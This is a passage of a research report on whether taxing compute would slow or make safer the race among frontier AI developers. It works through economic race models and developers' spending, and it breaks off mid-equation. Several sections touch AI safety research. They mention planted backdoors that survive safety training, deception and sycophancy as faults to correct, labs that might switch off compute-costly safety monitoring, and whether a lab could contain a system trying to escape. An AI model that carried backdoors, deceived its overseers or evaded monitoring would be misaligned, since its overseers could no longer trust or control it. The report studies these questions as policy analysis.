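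The delay from an equal tax also depends on how a developer uses its compute. Serving paying customers took at most 27 per cent of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's compute in 2025 was split about evenly between serving customers and research, including training. Suppose both have fixed budgets, pay a 20 per cent tax on all compute, and keep the amount that serves customers unchanged because it brings in revenue. Their other compute would then absorb the whole cut, shrinking by about 23 per cent for a developer with Anthropic's mix and 33 per cent for one with OpenAI's. If compute doubles every six months, the tax would delay the first by 2.2 months and the second by 3.5. A tax on training compute alone would avoid this difference.

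### Better algorithms and untaxed researchers

Developers also make progress by finding methods that need less compute. If compute doubles every six months and better methods halve the compute needed every twelve, effective compute doubles every four months. A 100 per cent tax then delays a developer by four months instead of six. If one developer's methods improve twice as fast, the tax delays it by only three months, so it gains a month on the other. These rates of algorithmic progress are assumed for illustration.

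The real rate is hard to estimate. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of running a language model at a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level. Cheaper chips and lower profit margins may account for some of that fall, and the cost of running a model isn't the cost of training one. The range shows that efficiency can improve very fast, but it can't be used in the formula as a rate of algorithmic progress in training.

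Algorithmic progress may also depend on the taxed compute. Epoch AI found that final training runs account for a small share of spending on research compute at OpenAI and at two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. At OpenAI in 2024, most of the rest went to research and experiments. A tax that reduced experiments would probably slow algorithmic progress, and a model that ignores this effect would underestimate the delay. The tax would slow a developer less if it could copy its rivals' methods instead of running all the experiments itself.

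Researchers are the main input that a compute tax leaves out. Compute and infrastructure made up $7.33 billion of Anthropic's $12.65 billion in operating expenses in 2025, or 58 per cent, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings* (2026). The figures for the first half of 2026 imply about 53 per cent. In Epoch AI's breakdown of 2025 accounts, compute was 57 per cent of expenses at MiniMax and staff were 15 per cent, while at Z.ai the shares were 62 and 23 per cent.

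Suppose capability is C^a·L^(1−a), where C is compute and L is the number of researchers. A developer with a fixed budget then spends a share a of it on compute whatever the price, so a tax on compute reduces the amount it buys but not its staff. At a = 0.58, a 20 per cent tax lowers capability by about 10 per cent. If every developer has the same a, the ratio of their capabilities stays the same, so the tax doesn't change anyone's chance of winning a Tullock contest. If two developers were equally capable before the tax but spent 70 and 50 per cent of their budgets on compute, a 100 per cent tax would lower the first one's chance of winning from 50 to 46.5 per cent.

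The actual shares are much closer together than that. The difference between MiniMax and Z.ai would change their odds by less than 1 per cent under a 20 per cent tax. These are shares of all expenses, including serving customers, so they are only a rough guide to research spending. The share of untaxed work may also be shrinking. According to Epoch AI, spending by OpenAI's researchers on coding agents, which run on compute, has recently doubled about every month.

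### Which measure fits AI?

Measuring a lead in months, as a ratio of compute or in points of capability can amount to the same thing. If compute doubles every six months, a developer six months ahead has twice its rival's compute. If each doubling adds a fixed number of points to capability, it is also ahead by that number of points. An equal proportional cut in both developers' compute then leaves all three measures of the lead unchanged.

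Jensen and colleagues' contest also matches Gan's under these conditions. A lead of L months makes the ratio of compute 2^(L/6), so the odds in Jensen and colleagues' contest are 2^(βL/6). With β at about 0.65, this equals Gan's formula with his calibrated sensitivity to a lead. The match isn't evidence that either number is right, because Gan chose the sensitivity to make his labs race at an assumed speed and didn't estimate it from market shares.

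When progress speeds up, the same lead in time becomes a larger lead in capability. In Gan's scenario, a lab takes about 15 months to cover the first half of the capability index and three to cover the second. A rival three months behind would therefore be half the index behind when the leader finished, but a year earlier the same three months would have been a much smaller gap.

Among real models, the leader's margin depends heavily on what one measures. In June, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) put the best open-weight models (those anyone can download) about four months behind the best closed ones, or 8 points on its capabilities index. Epoch AI later put the lag at six to seven months on cybersecurity tasks. In September, it scored OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 166 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 164 on the general index, but Fable 5.1 was ahead by 167 to 164 on software engineering.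 The two companies therefore lead in different markets, which a single number for the leader's margin would not show.

Raw compute seems a poor guide to commercial success. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.74 million Nvidia H100 chips and Anthropic 1.19 million, according to Epoch AI's median estimates. In a Tullock contest between the two with β = 0.65, Anthropic would have a 44 per cent chance of winning. Yet Tom's Hardware calculates that Anthropic's revenue was running at about $46 billion a year by the second quarter of 2026, compared with just over $40 billion for OpenAI in August. These figures cover only two companies during very fast growth, and current revenue isn't the prize at the end of the race. But they suggest that B, which covers everything a developer does well besides buying chips, can outweigh a moderate difference in compute.

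Months are probably the best measure of a lead if the prize goes to whoever first reaches a particular capability, such as an AI that can automate AI research. They also suit a market in which customers switch to the newest model, because a lead then lasts until a rival catches up. The difference in capability is more relevant to the leader's choice of safety, since that choice depends on whether a rival could overtake by skimping on safety.

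Based on the evidence about growth, a 20 per cent tax would delay most developers by one to four months if their budgets stayed fixed, and by less if they could raise more money. Differences in how developers use compute could lengthen or shorten a lead by about a month, which would matter much more to a leader two months ahead than to one a year ahead.

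## Is a later finish safer?

A delay of a few months makes the race safer only if someone uses the time to learn how to make AI safer. Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* gives a way to work out how much a month of delay could be worth, because safety research in his model continues while capability progress slows. The model has no tax, so the tax results below come from adding one to his equations.

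### Capability, knowledge and two kinds of hazard

Each lab in Gan's model goes through a takeoff period, which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. An index F measures capability from 0 at the start of the period to 1 at the end. At full speed, a lab puts 50 per cent of its compute into capability research, 5 per cent into safety research and the rest into serving customers, and it finishes the takeoff in 18 months.

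Meanwhile, safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, S, which grows by σ = 0.086 a month. Half of that growth needs no dedicated compute. The hazard at any moment is

λ = [h(F) + k(F)·v]·e^(−S)

where v is the speed at which capability is rising. The term h is the state hazard, the danger of having a system of that capability in use. It adds up month by month. The term k is the step hazard, the danger of training a stronger system that nobody yet understands. It adds up with each gain in capability, however long the gain takes. Knowledge reduces both, and a year's worth cuts the hazard at every later level to 36 per cent of what it would have been.

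Suppose the state hazard is 1 per cent a month and the next step in capability adds 2 per cent. A lab that takes two months to complete the step faces a total hazard of 4 per cent, and a lab that takes four months faces 6 per cent. Going slowly is more dangerous here because neither lab learns anything along the way.

### What is a month worth?

Gan defines the value of a month as

V = H′(x)/τ(x)

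where x is the share of compute in capability research, H′(x) is the total hazard that a little more research adds, and τ(x) is the number of months it saves. (In the patent-race models, V was the prize.) At full speed V is 8.3 per cent a month, so finishing one month later would lower the total hazard from 1.386 to about 1.303 and the probability of catastrophe from 75 to about 73 per cent.

That figure is the difference between two effects. An extra month of learning removes about 10.8 per cent, and an extra month of exposure to capable systems adds about 2.6. If safety knowledge doesn't improve with time, σ is zero and only the exposure effect remains, so V is negative at every research share. In the simplest case, with a constant state hazard of 1 per cent a month and no step hazard, each month of delay adds exactly 1 per cent.

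It also matters when the delay comes. Suppose a lab stops capability research for one month, keeps up its normal safety research and then follows its old schedule a month late. The pause lowers the total hazard if

(1 − e^(−σ)) × (hazard still to come) > hazard during the pause.

The table applies this test to Gan's baseline. The figures are calculations from his formulas, not results he reports.

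| Pause begins | Hazard during the pause | Later hazard removed | Net change in total hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.2% | 11.4% | −11.2% |
| Month 15, halfway up the capability index | 5.1% | 8.6% | −3.5% |
| Month 17 | 17.5% | 5.5% | +12.1% |

The break-even point comes just before month 16. Putting the freed research compute into safety would make learning about twice as fast but move that point by less than a month.

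A compute tax would put most of its delay early. If a 100 per cent tax halved a lab's research compute and the lab didn't change its shares, 3.7 of the 4.1 months lost would fall in the first half of the capability index. The probability of catastrophe would drop from 75 to 66 per cent. (Learning in Gan's model depends on the share of compute in safety research and not on the amount, so the tax doesn't slow it.)

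### Why racing labs turn the month down

If a month is worth that much, the labs might be expected to take it. Gan's racing condition explains why they don't. With N labs, they stop speeding up when

V = Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

Here r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how strongly the prize depends on arriving early, and π is the prize's share of everything the labs stand to gain. Gan sets N = 3, r = 0.25 per cent, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5.

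Consider one lab deciding whether to finish a month later. Waiting costs it 0.25 per cent of its stake, meaning the value it expects from finishing, including its chance at the prize. Its rivals also gain a month on it, and the worse odds of winning cost it another κ(N − 1)π/N, or 2.5 per cent. Against this total of 2.75 per cent, the lab counts only a third of the hazard it removes, because each lab carries a third of the industry's hazard. The month therefore has to remove three times 2.75, or about 8.3 per cent, before the lab will accept it. That hurdle has three parts:

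- **Discounting** (r) contributes 0.25 per cent.
- **The hazard that falls on the other labs**, (N − 1)r, contributes 0.5 per cent.
- **The contest for the prize**, κ(N − 1)π, contributes 7.5 per cent.

If a common rule makes every lab finish a month later, no lab's odds of winning change. Together, the labs take all the hazard into account, and they lose only the 0.25 per cent from discounting over that month. They should keep slowing down until V falls to 0.25 per cent.

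| | Share of compute in capability research | Finish | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three racing labs | 50% | Month 18 | 75% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | Month 30 | 47% |
| Common rule, no limit on delay | 0.06% | Month 69 | 6% |

These results are consequences of a scenario, not estimates. The 18 months, the 75 per cent and the three labs come from AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026), which offers them "for the sake of example" and describes its authors as highly uncertain about the speed of takeoff and the difficulty of alignment. Gan sets σ to match the same example's 40 per cent risk under strict regulation, then chooses κ so that racing labs put half their compute into research.

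The direction of the result stays the same under some large changes to the assumptions. If the takeoff takes 36 months at full speed, a common 12-month delay cuts the risk from 75 to 43 per cent. If the full-speed risk is 25 per cent instead of 75, the racing hurdle falls to 1.7 per cent a month, which is still about seven times the hurdle under the common rule.

### A charge for arriving early

Now suppose the government charges each lab a fraction t of its expected stake for every month by which it finishes earlier. The lab's gain from a month saved falls from 2.75 per cent to 2.75 − t, so its hurdle falls to three times that. To bring the hurdle down to the common rule's 0.25 per cent, the tax must satisfy

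3 × (2.75 − t) = 0.25, or t = (8.25 − 0.25)/3 ≈ 2.7 per cent.

For a lab with an expected stake of $1 trillion, that is about $27 billion for each month. Gan didn't propose this rate, which is calculated here from his condition.

The tax needs a target date, in this case month 69, after which finishing later no longer lowers a lab's bill. Otherwise, a lab could give up on the prize and keep cutting its bill by delaying forever. If the tax worked, every lab would finish on the target date and the tax would collect no money.

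A smaller charge would delay the finish less. At 1.25 per cent the hurdle is 4.5 per cent, the same as when Gan makes the contest half as decisive. The labs then finish after 29.4 months with a 49 per cent risk, so less than half the full charge delays the finish by about a year. But the right rate depends heavily on the danger. In the scenario with a 25 per cent full-speed risk, the charge that matches the common rule is only about 0.5 per cent.

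A uniform compute tax has much less effect in this model if the labs can respond to it. Suppose a 20 per cent tax reduces every lab's compute by a sixth. The labs can restore their research compute by raising its share from 50 to 60 per cent, and still finish in month 18, as they would without the tax. They would have an incentive to do this because the tax doesn't change the racing condition. Customers would get about a third less compute.

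That response is unrealistically strong, because Gan leaves customer revenue out of the labs' payoff. A real lab that cut off its customers would soon struggle to pay for chips. But any lab that can move some compute from customers to research will lose less time than the calculations with fixed shares suggest.

### A safety threshold that advances on its own

In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, safety also improves over time, because the safety threshold, the level that safety research has reached, rises at a fixed speed. The cutoffs of 0.5 and 1 given earlier for the effective hazard were for one set of numbers. In general, the cutoffs depend on g, the threshold's speed when the firms' top speed is 1; α, the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profit; and β, the rate at which its rival's progress lowers it. Only racing lasts when the effective hazard is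 below (1 − g)(α − β), and only pacing lasts when it is above (1 − g)α. Between these cutoffs, either can last.

The factor 1 − g is the speed at which a racing firm pulls away from safety research. If a tax lowered both firms' top speed from 1 to m, that factor would become m − g, and both cutoffs would fall. The firms would have less to gain by breaking away, so a smaller danger would be enough to deter them. The published model has no tax, but this result follows from measuring capability in units of the new top speed.

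The effective hazard may fall too, because a slower race stays closer to the threshold. The table uses the earlier example (α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5). In one column, the hazard rises steadily with the leader's distance above the threshold, as in Fudenberg and Koh's example, while in the last column it is constant above the threshold.

| Top speed | Lower and upper cutoffs | Effective hazard if it rises with distance | Effective hazard if it is constant |
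|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.50 and 1.00 | 0.90 (both possible) | 0.90 (both possible) |
| 0.8 | 0.30 and 0.60 | 0.59 (both possible) | 0.90 (pacing) |
| 0.7 | 0.20 and 0.40 | 0.42 (pacing) | 0.90 (pacing) |

A tax that cut the top speed by 30 per cent would therefore rule out perpetual racing in both cases. Milder dangers are harder to deal with. Fudenberg and Koh prove that racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety research moves almost as fast as the firms can, so it can also survive a tax that slows the firms almost to the speed of safety research. If the hazard in the example rose a quarter less steeply, racing would survive any tax that left the firms even slightly faster than safety research. The danger would disappear only at a top speed of 0.5, because firms that started level with the threshold could then never pass it.

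Two evenly matched firms that are already far above the threshold prefer to keep racing, because waiting for safety research to catch up would expose them to the hazard for a long time and reduce their growth. A late tax may slow such firms without making them want to pace. A constant compute tax also delays developers only once, so a government would have to keep raising the rate to get the effect in the table.

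### Does safety research need stronger systems?

Both models assume that time produces safety. But some safety research may require the dangerous systems themselves, because researchers can't study a kind of misbehaviour that no existing model shows. If knowledge depended only on the capability reached, slowing down would add exposure without adding knowledge, so V would be negative.

Gan's two effects show how far this objection has to go. Suppose only a fraction a of safety learning comes with time and the rest comes with capability. At full speed, V becomes roughly 10.8a − 2.6, which is positive as long as a is above about 0.24. So in his baseline, a slightly later finish is still safer if at least a quarter of the learning comes with time. (The split is an extension of the model, and nobody has measured a.)

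The AI Futures Project makes a related argument that a month of delay is much more valuable near the end of the race, when smarter AIs can help with alignment research. It criticises fixed limits on research compute because most of the delay they create comes while AIs are less capable. A compute tax has the same weakness. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) also often favours moving quickly to AGI and then pausing briefly before full deployment.

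This seems to contradict the table of pauses, in which stopping in month 17 did harm. It did harm because Gan's state hazard continues while the most capable systems stay in use. If a lab could lock a new system away and let only safety researchers use it, much of that hazard might disappear, and a late pause could be the better one. None of these models covers whether a lab's security could contain a system that is trying to get out.

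Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, treats the productivity of safety research as unknown and asks what limits on hazard and delay a regulator could still promise. He considers a limit on monthly hazard close to the 1 per cent in the AI Futures Project's example. Without any safety knowledge, the final system's hazard would be about 57 times that limit, so researchers would have to halve it 5.8 times. With all compute in safety research, each halving takes 2.9 months, or about 17 months in total. The limit can be met with no more than a year's delay only if safety research is at least 57 per cent as productive as the scenario assumes. If it is only half as productive, no policy can meet the hazard limit within that delay.

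### Is standing still dangerous, and do chips pile up?

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) argue in *Existential Risk and Growth* that stagnation isn't safe once any risky technology exists. Faster development can bring protective technologies sooner, and it makes societies richer and more willing to pay for safety. The growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically positive and may easily be high. In a 2024 draft, they also argue that acceleration shortens the time spent at each level of technology, which is Gan's exposure effect.

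Their argument applies less directly to a tax on frontier AI, because they consider the speed of technology as a whole. Gan points out in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* that a policy can also change technology's direction by moving compute between safety and capability. A tax on capability research alone would slow the source of the danger without slowing vaccines or safety research. A tax on all computing is closer to the general slowdown they warn about.

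If factories keep making chips during a delay, developers will have more when it ends and may make up the lost time in a burst. By Gan's equations, a lab that would normally finish in 18 months, but paused capability research for the first 12 and then resumed its normal research share, would need only 11.2 more months. The year's pause would delay it by just over five months. The AI Futures Project adds that companies could stockpile training data during a pause and find ways to run their models more cheaply.

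In Gan's model, the step hazard depends on how far capability rises, not how fast, so a burst isn't more dangerous in itself. But in a passage that 2PM's *Strategy* (2026) quotes, Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that faster growth raises the risk of the transition if the hazard grows more than in proportion to the rate of experimentation. Two years of experiments packed into one would then be more dangerous than the same experiments spread over two.

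*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* partly answers this question. Compute quadruples in a year, so a lab that starts a year late can follow the original schedule with an eighth of its compute instead of half. Gan would put the compute this frees into safety research. In his scenario, a lab that first learns and then replays its old schedule in this way can reduce the risk to 8 per cent, even if safety research is only just productive enough for the plan to work. But someone has to keep the lab from spending more than an eighth of its compute on the schedule. A tax on buying chips would help if it led manufacturers to make fewer of them, whereas a temporary tax on using chips would leave the chips available when it ended.

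### What does the delay cost?

Customers bear part of the loss. The plan that lowers the risk to 8 per cent reduces the value of AI services over five years by 13 per cent. If safety research is as productive as Gan's scenario assumes, the version with the smallest loss needs only 7.5 months of learning and reduces that value by 4.1 per cent.

Bostrom counts lives as well. About 170,000 people die every day, and a safe superintelligence might prevent most of those deaths by curing disease and ageing. A year's delay would then lead to about 62 million deaths. He considers only the interests of people now alive, who have about 40 years left on average and might have 1,400 if superintelligence went well. If the only choice were to launch now or never, launching would raise their life expectancy as long as the risk of everyone dying was below 97 per cent.

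When people can choose to wait, the answer is less one-sided. According to Bostrom, Binder found in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) that waiting should end when safety's proportional rate of improvement has fallen to the background hazard of waiting. That hazard is about 0.2 per cent a month for people with 40 years left and a constant risk of death. In Gan's main scenario, V at full speed is far higher, at 8.3 per cent a month. It is still well above the hazard, at 1.7 per cent, when the full-speed risk is 25 per cent. When that risk is 5 per cent, V is only 0.31 per cent, so even a short delay would barely be worth it. This comparison is this report's own, and it assumes that Gan's catastrophe kills everyone.

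Bostrom's tables follow a similar pattern. When the initial risk is low, he recommends launching as soon as possible unless safety is improving very quickly. Higher risks usually justify waiting a few months to several years. He also warns that badly implemented pauses could do more harm than good. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom reads Bostrom's paper as a case for accelerationism, which Haggstrom finds abhorrent in present circumstances.

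Bostrom is more cautious about what *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* shows. In the forum version, he says he had also planned to analyse timing with the aim of minimising existential risk, but left this out for length. In the discussion of the paper, he adds that he wouldn't endorse the interests of existing people as the right standard, all things considered. Counting future generations would make a catastrophe much worse relative to a year's delay, and would justify waiting for smaller gains in safety.

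## What if safety research needs the taxed compute too?

Much of the compute tax's benefit in Gan's *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* comes from the assumption that the tax doesn't slow safety research. In the model, half of safety learning needs dedicated compute, and that half grows with the square root of safety's share of the lab's compute. If it depended on the amount of compute rather than the share, a 100 per cent tax would slow learning by about 15 per cent, since ½ + ½√½ is about 0.85.

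| | Finish | Safety knowledge at the finish |
|---|---|---|
| No tax | Month 18 | 1.55 |
| 100% tax, learning unaffected | Month 22.1 | 1.90 |
| 100% tax, learning 15% slower | Month 22.1 | 1.62 |

With slower learning, the four extra months add very little knowledge, and the lab spends longer exposed to capable systems. By a rough calculation from Gan's equations, the tax leaves the probability of catastrophe at about 75 per cent instead of lowering it to 66.

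### A model of compute prices

In the race model of Jensen and colleagues, safety does depend on the amount of compute. A developer's capability is p = B·C^β, where C is the compute it uses for capability. Its odds of causing no disaster are s = A·S^α·p^(−θ), where S is the compute it uses for safety and θ is the strength of the safety penalty from greater capability.

Jensen and colleagues modeled capability as a power law in compute because the performance of neural networks tends to grow that way in experiments. They found much less research on how safety grows with compute and assumed that it follows a similar law.

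To find an equilibrium, their computer program starts with a guess at each developer's C and S. It then repeatedly works out each developer's best reply to the other's last choice until the choices stop changing. This isn't guaranteed to happen, but Jensen and colleagues say the method works well in practice.

They test their claims with the same program. They state a hypothesis, solve the model for a finite set of parameter values, and accept the hypothesis if it holds for all of them. They acknowledge that claims accepted this way aren't strict mathematical results.

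### When dearer compute makes developers safer

Their first claim is that when the developers are identical, a higher price of compute raises safety if and only if θ > α/β. The reasoning starts by putting the equation for p into the one for s:

s = (A/B^θ)·S^α·C^(−θβ)

One per cent more safety compute raises the odds by about α per cent, and one per cent more capability compute lowers them by about θβ per cent. If a developer multiplies both by the same number c, its odds change by a factor of c^(α − θβ). When θβ is larger than α, the harm from a stronger system outweighs the benefit of more safety research, so a developer with less of both is safer. That condition is the same as θ > α/β. (The introduction to the paper words the condition the wrong way round, but the claim itself and the equations agree.)

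For example, suppose that α = β = 0.5, so the dividing line is θ = 1. Each developer starts with odds of 4 of causing no disaster, which is an 80 per cent chance, so the chance that neither causes one is 64 per cent. Now suppose both kinds of compute are halved.

- With θ = 2, each developer's odds rise to about 5.7 and the joint chance of safety rises to about 72 per cent.
- With θ = 0.5, the odds fall to about 3.4 and the joint chance falls to about 59 per cent.

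Real developers wouldn't necessarily cut both kinds of compute by half. At odds of 4, improving the odds by one per cent raises a developer's chance of causing no disaster by 0.2 per cent. At odds of 5.7, the same improvement raises it by 0.15 per cent. A developer that has become safer therefore gains less from further safety research and moves some compute back to capability. The last two rows of the table allow for this. They come from solving for the developers' best replies with d, the developer's loss from a disaster, set to 0. Jensen and colleagues don't report these figures.

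| Chance that neither developer causes a disaster | θ = 2 | θ = 1 | θ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tax | 64% | 64% | 64% |
| Both kinds of compute halved | 72% | 64% | 59% |
| 100% tax, developers choose again | 66% | 64% | 61% |
| 20% tax, developers choose again | 64.5% | 64% | 63.1% |

With θ = 2, the 100 per cent tax leads each developer to cut its safety compute by 52 per cent but its capability compute by only 36 per cent. This undoes about three quarters of the improvement that halving both would have brought. With θ = 0.5, each developer cuts safety compute by 48 per cent and capability compute by 54 per cent. Both results go in the direction Jensen and colleagues claim, but the effects are small. A 20 per cent tax changes the chance of safety by less than one percentage point either way.

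The price has no effect on safety at the dividing line, θ = α/β, and this can be shown by hand. There, a developer's safety depends only on the ratio of S to C. The ratio it prefers depends on how safe it already is, on d and on the number of developers, but not on the price, because the two kinds of compute cost the same. This is true for any number of identical developers, so adding rivals changes how safe the race is but doesn't move the dividing line.

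Jensen and colleagues find the same condition when only the winner can cause a disaster. In their model, developers can't enter or leave the race, so their claim doesn't cover a tax high enough to drive one out.

### Researchers don't pay the tax

All safety in this model comes from compute, but safety research also needs people, whom a compute tax doesn't touch. So does capability research. Suppose that compute has a weight of m in safety research and a in capability research, that researchers make up the rest, and that their numbers stay the same. The condition for a uniform cut in compute to improve safety then becomes

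θ > (α·m)/(β·a).

If safety and capability research rely on compute equally, m and a cancel and the original condition returns. If α = β and compute has a weight of 0.6 in capability research but only 0.3 in safety research, the dividing line falls from 1 to 0.5. Cutting everyone's compute is then more likely to help. (This extension leaves out the developers' further adjustments, as the halving example did.)

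A good deal of safety research seems to need few chips. The Alignment Project, a research fund created by the UK AI Security Institute, supports work in game theory, economics and cryptography, typically with grants of £50,000 to £1 million. Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* also reports OpenAI's view that frontier developers are uniquely placed to do research that depends on large-scale computing and advanced models. Within safety research, a compute tax would fall mainly on this compute-heavy work.

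AI agents could make safety research more dependent on compute by replacing some human researchers. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had agents invent and test training methods against ten known faults, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Each method got about 30 minutes of training on one high-end chip. On the seven faults for which experienced human researchers also proposed ideas, the agents' best method beat the best human one, though the humans couldn't test and revise theirs. The agents' winning score was also somewhat inflated because it was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

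An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the human researchers received $150. A 20 per cent compute tax, passed on in full, would raise the agent's cost to only $4.80 an hour. The training for 150 attempts would take about 75 hours on a single chip, so a tax would hardly discourage this work. But the agents mostly worked on small models and on faults that existing tests can measure. Chen and colleagues cite a warning that automated researchers can be dangerous on tasks where flawed human judgement would let their mistakes through, and more compute wouldn't solve that problem.

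*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) sketches a larger programme in which each generation of agents helps align the next, and agents take over a growing share of the research. This would raise m, perhaps to nearly 1. Agents are taking over capability research too, which raises a, so the effect on the dividing line depends on which kind of research they take over faster.

### How fast does the need for safety compute grow?

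The values of θ, α and β aren't known, but the condition can be restated in terms researchers can measure. A developer that adds capability compute must increase its safety compute in proportion to C^(θβ/α) to keep its odds constant. If that exponent is above 1, safety needs a growing share of compute and θ is above α/β. If it is below 1, safety needs a shrinking share, and making compute more expensive for everybody lowers safety in the model of Jensen and colleagues.

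Canale (2026) estimates exponents of this kind in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, but relative to model size rather than capability compute, and doesn't connect them to the model of Jensen and colleagues. In data on Pythia, a family of open models, the compute needed to keep attacks from succeeding more than 10 per cent of the time grew as model size to the power 0.60, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.42 to 0.78. A model ten times larger therefore needed about four times as much compute for defence. If training compute grows faster than model size, the exponent relative to training compute is lower.

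Canale also trained Qwen2.5 models with between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters to correct four other faults:

| Fault | Exponent | Result |
|---|---|---|
| False answers | −0.05 | Larger models needed about the same compute |
| Risky stated dispositions | 0.48 | Need grew more slowly than size |
| Sycophancy | 0.89 | Too uncertain to classify |
| Planted backdoor | None | Depended on whether the trigger was known |

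A backdoor is hidden behaviour that a particular trigger switches on. When the trainers knew the trigger, 128 to 256 training examples removed the backdoor. When they didn't, it survived safety training at four of the five model sizes. The hard part was finding out what to correct, and Canale's exponents don't measure how much work that takes.

These results suggest that for some familiar faults, θ is below α/β and a uniform compute tax would make developers slightly less safe. They are weak evidence about frontier systems, and Canale, the paper's author, makes no claim about those. For the two faults with the clearest results, the exponents also rose towards 1 among the larger models. He proves that such a rise is expected when several risks grow at different rates, because the fastest-growing one eventually dominates. Suppose handling one risk takes N^0.5 units of compute and handling another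 takes 0.01·N^1.5, where N is size relative to the smallest model. The second takes less compute until N reaches 100, and more after that. A study that stopped at N = 20 would find an exponent well below 1 and miss the faster growth that follows.

Earlier research doesn't settle this either. Canale's review includes studies finding that backdoors persist most in the largest models, that a detector misses less deception as models grow, and that size is unrelated to how easily users can get around a model's safeguards. Jensen and colleagues suggest that cheaper compute might make AI safer in some cases, citing evidence that helpful and harmless models improve similarly with size. None of these studies measures θ, α and β together, so I wouldn't rely on any of them to predict whether a tax would raise or lower frontier safety.

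### What developers spend on safety now

Anthropic used about 6 per cent of its research compute for safety in one week of 2026, according to figures Gan cites. In 2023, OpenAI pledged to devote 20 per cent of the compute it had secured by then to aligning superintelligence over the next four years. Bengio and colleagues have called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use.

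The 6 per cent figure covers one week at one company, but if it is typical, a developer could easily protect its safety research from a moderate tax. Suppose a developer has 100 units of research compute, 6 of them for safety, and a 20 per cent tax reduces the total to 83.3. If the developer cuts safety and capability research equally, capability compute falls by 16.7 per cent. If it leaves safety alone, capability compute falls from 94 units to 77.3, or 17.8 per cent, which is only about one percentage point more. If safety's share were one third, protecting it would mean cutting capability compute by 25 per cent. So if a tax led a developer to cut safety research at today's level, pressure from rivals would be a more likely reason than a shortage of chips.

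Monitoring is different because the compute it needs grows with the work it covers. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* that OpenAI's new system for watching its riskiest work adds about 20 per cent to the compute that work uses. Suppose a budget buys 100 units of compute for training and 20 for monitoring. After a 20 per cent tax, it buys 100 units in total. The developer can keep the same proportions, with about 83 units for training and 17 for monitoring, or switch off the monitoring and train with 100 units, as before the tax.

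Switching off the monitoring would raise training compute by 20 per cent with or without the tax, so the tax doesn't increase the percentage gain. Switching it off might still tempt a developer that has promised investors or customers a model by a certain date. Monitoring that takes a constant percentage of compute corresponds to an exponent of exactly 1, the dividing line in the model of Jensen and colleagues. If the percentage has to rise as systems become better at hiding what they do, the exponent is above 1.

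### Few firms or many

In Jensen and colleagues' model, developers can buy as much compute as they are willing to pay for. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues instead give each firm scarce resources. A tax that reduces these resources, such as a licence fee, always delays AGI but can make a small number of firms less safe.

Below a critical number of firms, a firm expects to gain from achieving AGI, even allowing for the danger, and the tax could make the race less safe. With more firms than that, achieving AGI has a negative expected value for each firm, and the same tax could make the race safer.

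In an article by the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), Wioletta Dziuda, one of the economists, says "the answer isn't always to tax or restrict resources". The effect depends on firms having less left to spend, so it would be smaller if they could borrow more to cover the tax.

A government would find it hard to tell which side of the critical number it is on. Firms race on both sides, so heavy investment in AI doesn't settle the question, and neither do executives' warnings about catastrophe. A firm that considers the danger serious could still expect to gain from winning, or it could expect to lose and race because others are racing. The government would need to know what firms privately expect AGI to be worth to them, after allowing for the chance that it ends in disaster.

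Whether a tax makes the race safer depends on different facts in the two models. In Jensen and colleagues' model, it depends on how fast safety becomes harder as systems improve. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, it depends on how many firms are racing. If there are many firms and safety quickly becomes harder, a tax makes the race safer in both models. If there are few firms and safety becomes harder only slowly, a tax makes the race more dangerous in both. In the other two cases the models give opposite results, and a government would have to decide whether its developers are more like buyers who can always raise more money or firms with fixed resources.

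Because there are only a few developers at the frontier and the exponents for the faults Canale measured are mostly below 1, the evidence weakly suggests that a tax would lower safety. I would put little weight on this, because his evidence comes from small models and the worst risks may be ones whose exponents nobody has measured. Both models also leave out time. Gan describes the one by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues as a static race, and Jensen and colleagues leave a version with several periods to future work. A tax that slightly lowered safety at each level of capability could still be worthwhile if the delay gave researchers enough time to learn.

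In *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, his summary of the model, Jensen doubts that changing prices alone is an especially promising way to improve safety. The small effect of a 20 per cent tax in the example above supports that view. He thinks it would probably be much better to make a tax or subsidy depend on what developers do, for instance with a discount for those that pass a safety audit.

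## Can a tax make safety cheaper relative to speed?

A uniform compute tax raises the price of safety compute and capability compute together, so its effect on safety is small and can be positive or negative. A tax on capability compute alone has a larger effect, and in the same examples it always makes the race safer. A government could also make safety cheaper relative to capability by exempting safety compute from a tax, giving a tax credit for safety research, or charging developers for unsafe conduct. It could also spend the revenue from a compute tax on safety research.

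### Two prices instead of one

Jensen and colleagues set a single price for all compute. We instead let capability compute C cost r_C a unit and safety compute S cost r_S. As before, σ is the chance that nobody causes a disaster, q is the developer's chance of winning and d is its loss from a disaster. We write z for the chance that this developer causes a disaster.

One per cent more safety compute improves the developer's odds by α per cent, which raises σ by αz per cent. The developer buys safety compute until the last unit is worth its price, which happens when

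r_S·S = σα(q + d)z.

One per cent more capability compute improves its chance of winning but also worsens its odds of avoiding a disaster by θβ per cent. It stops buying when

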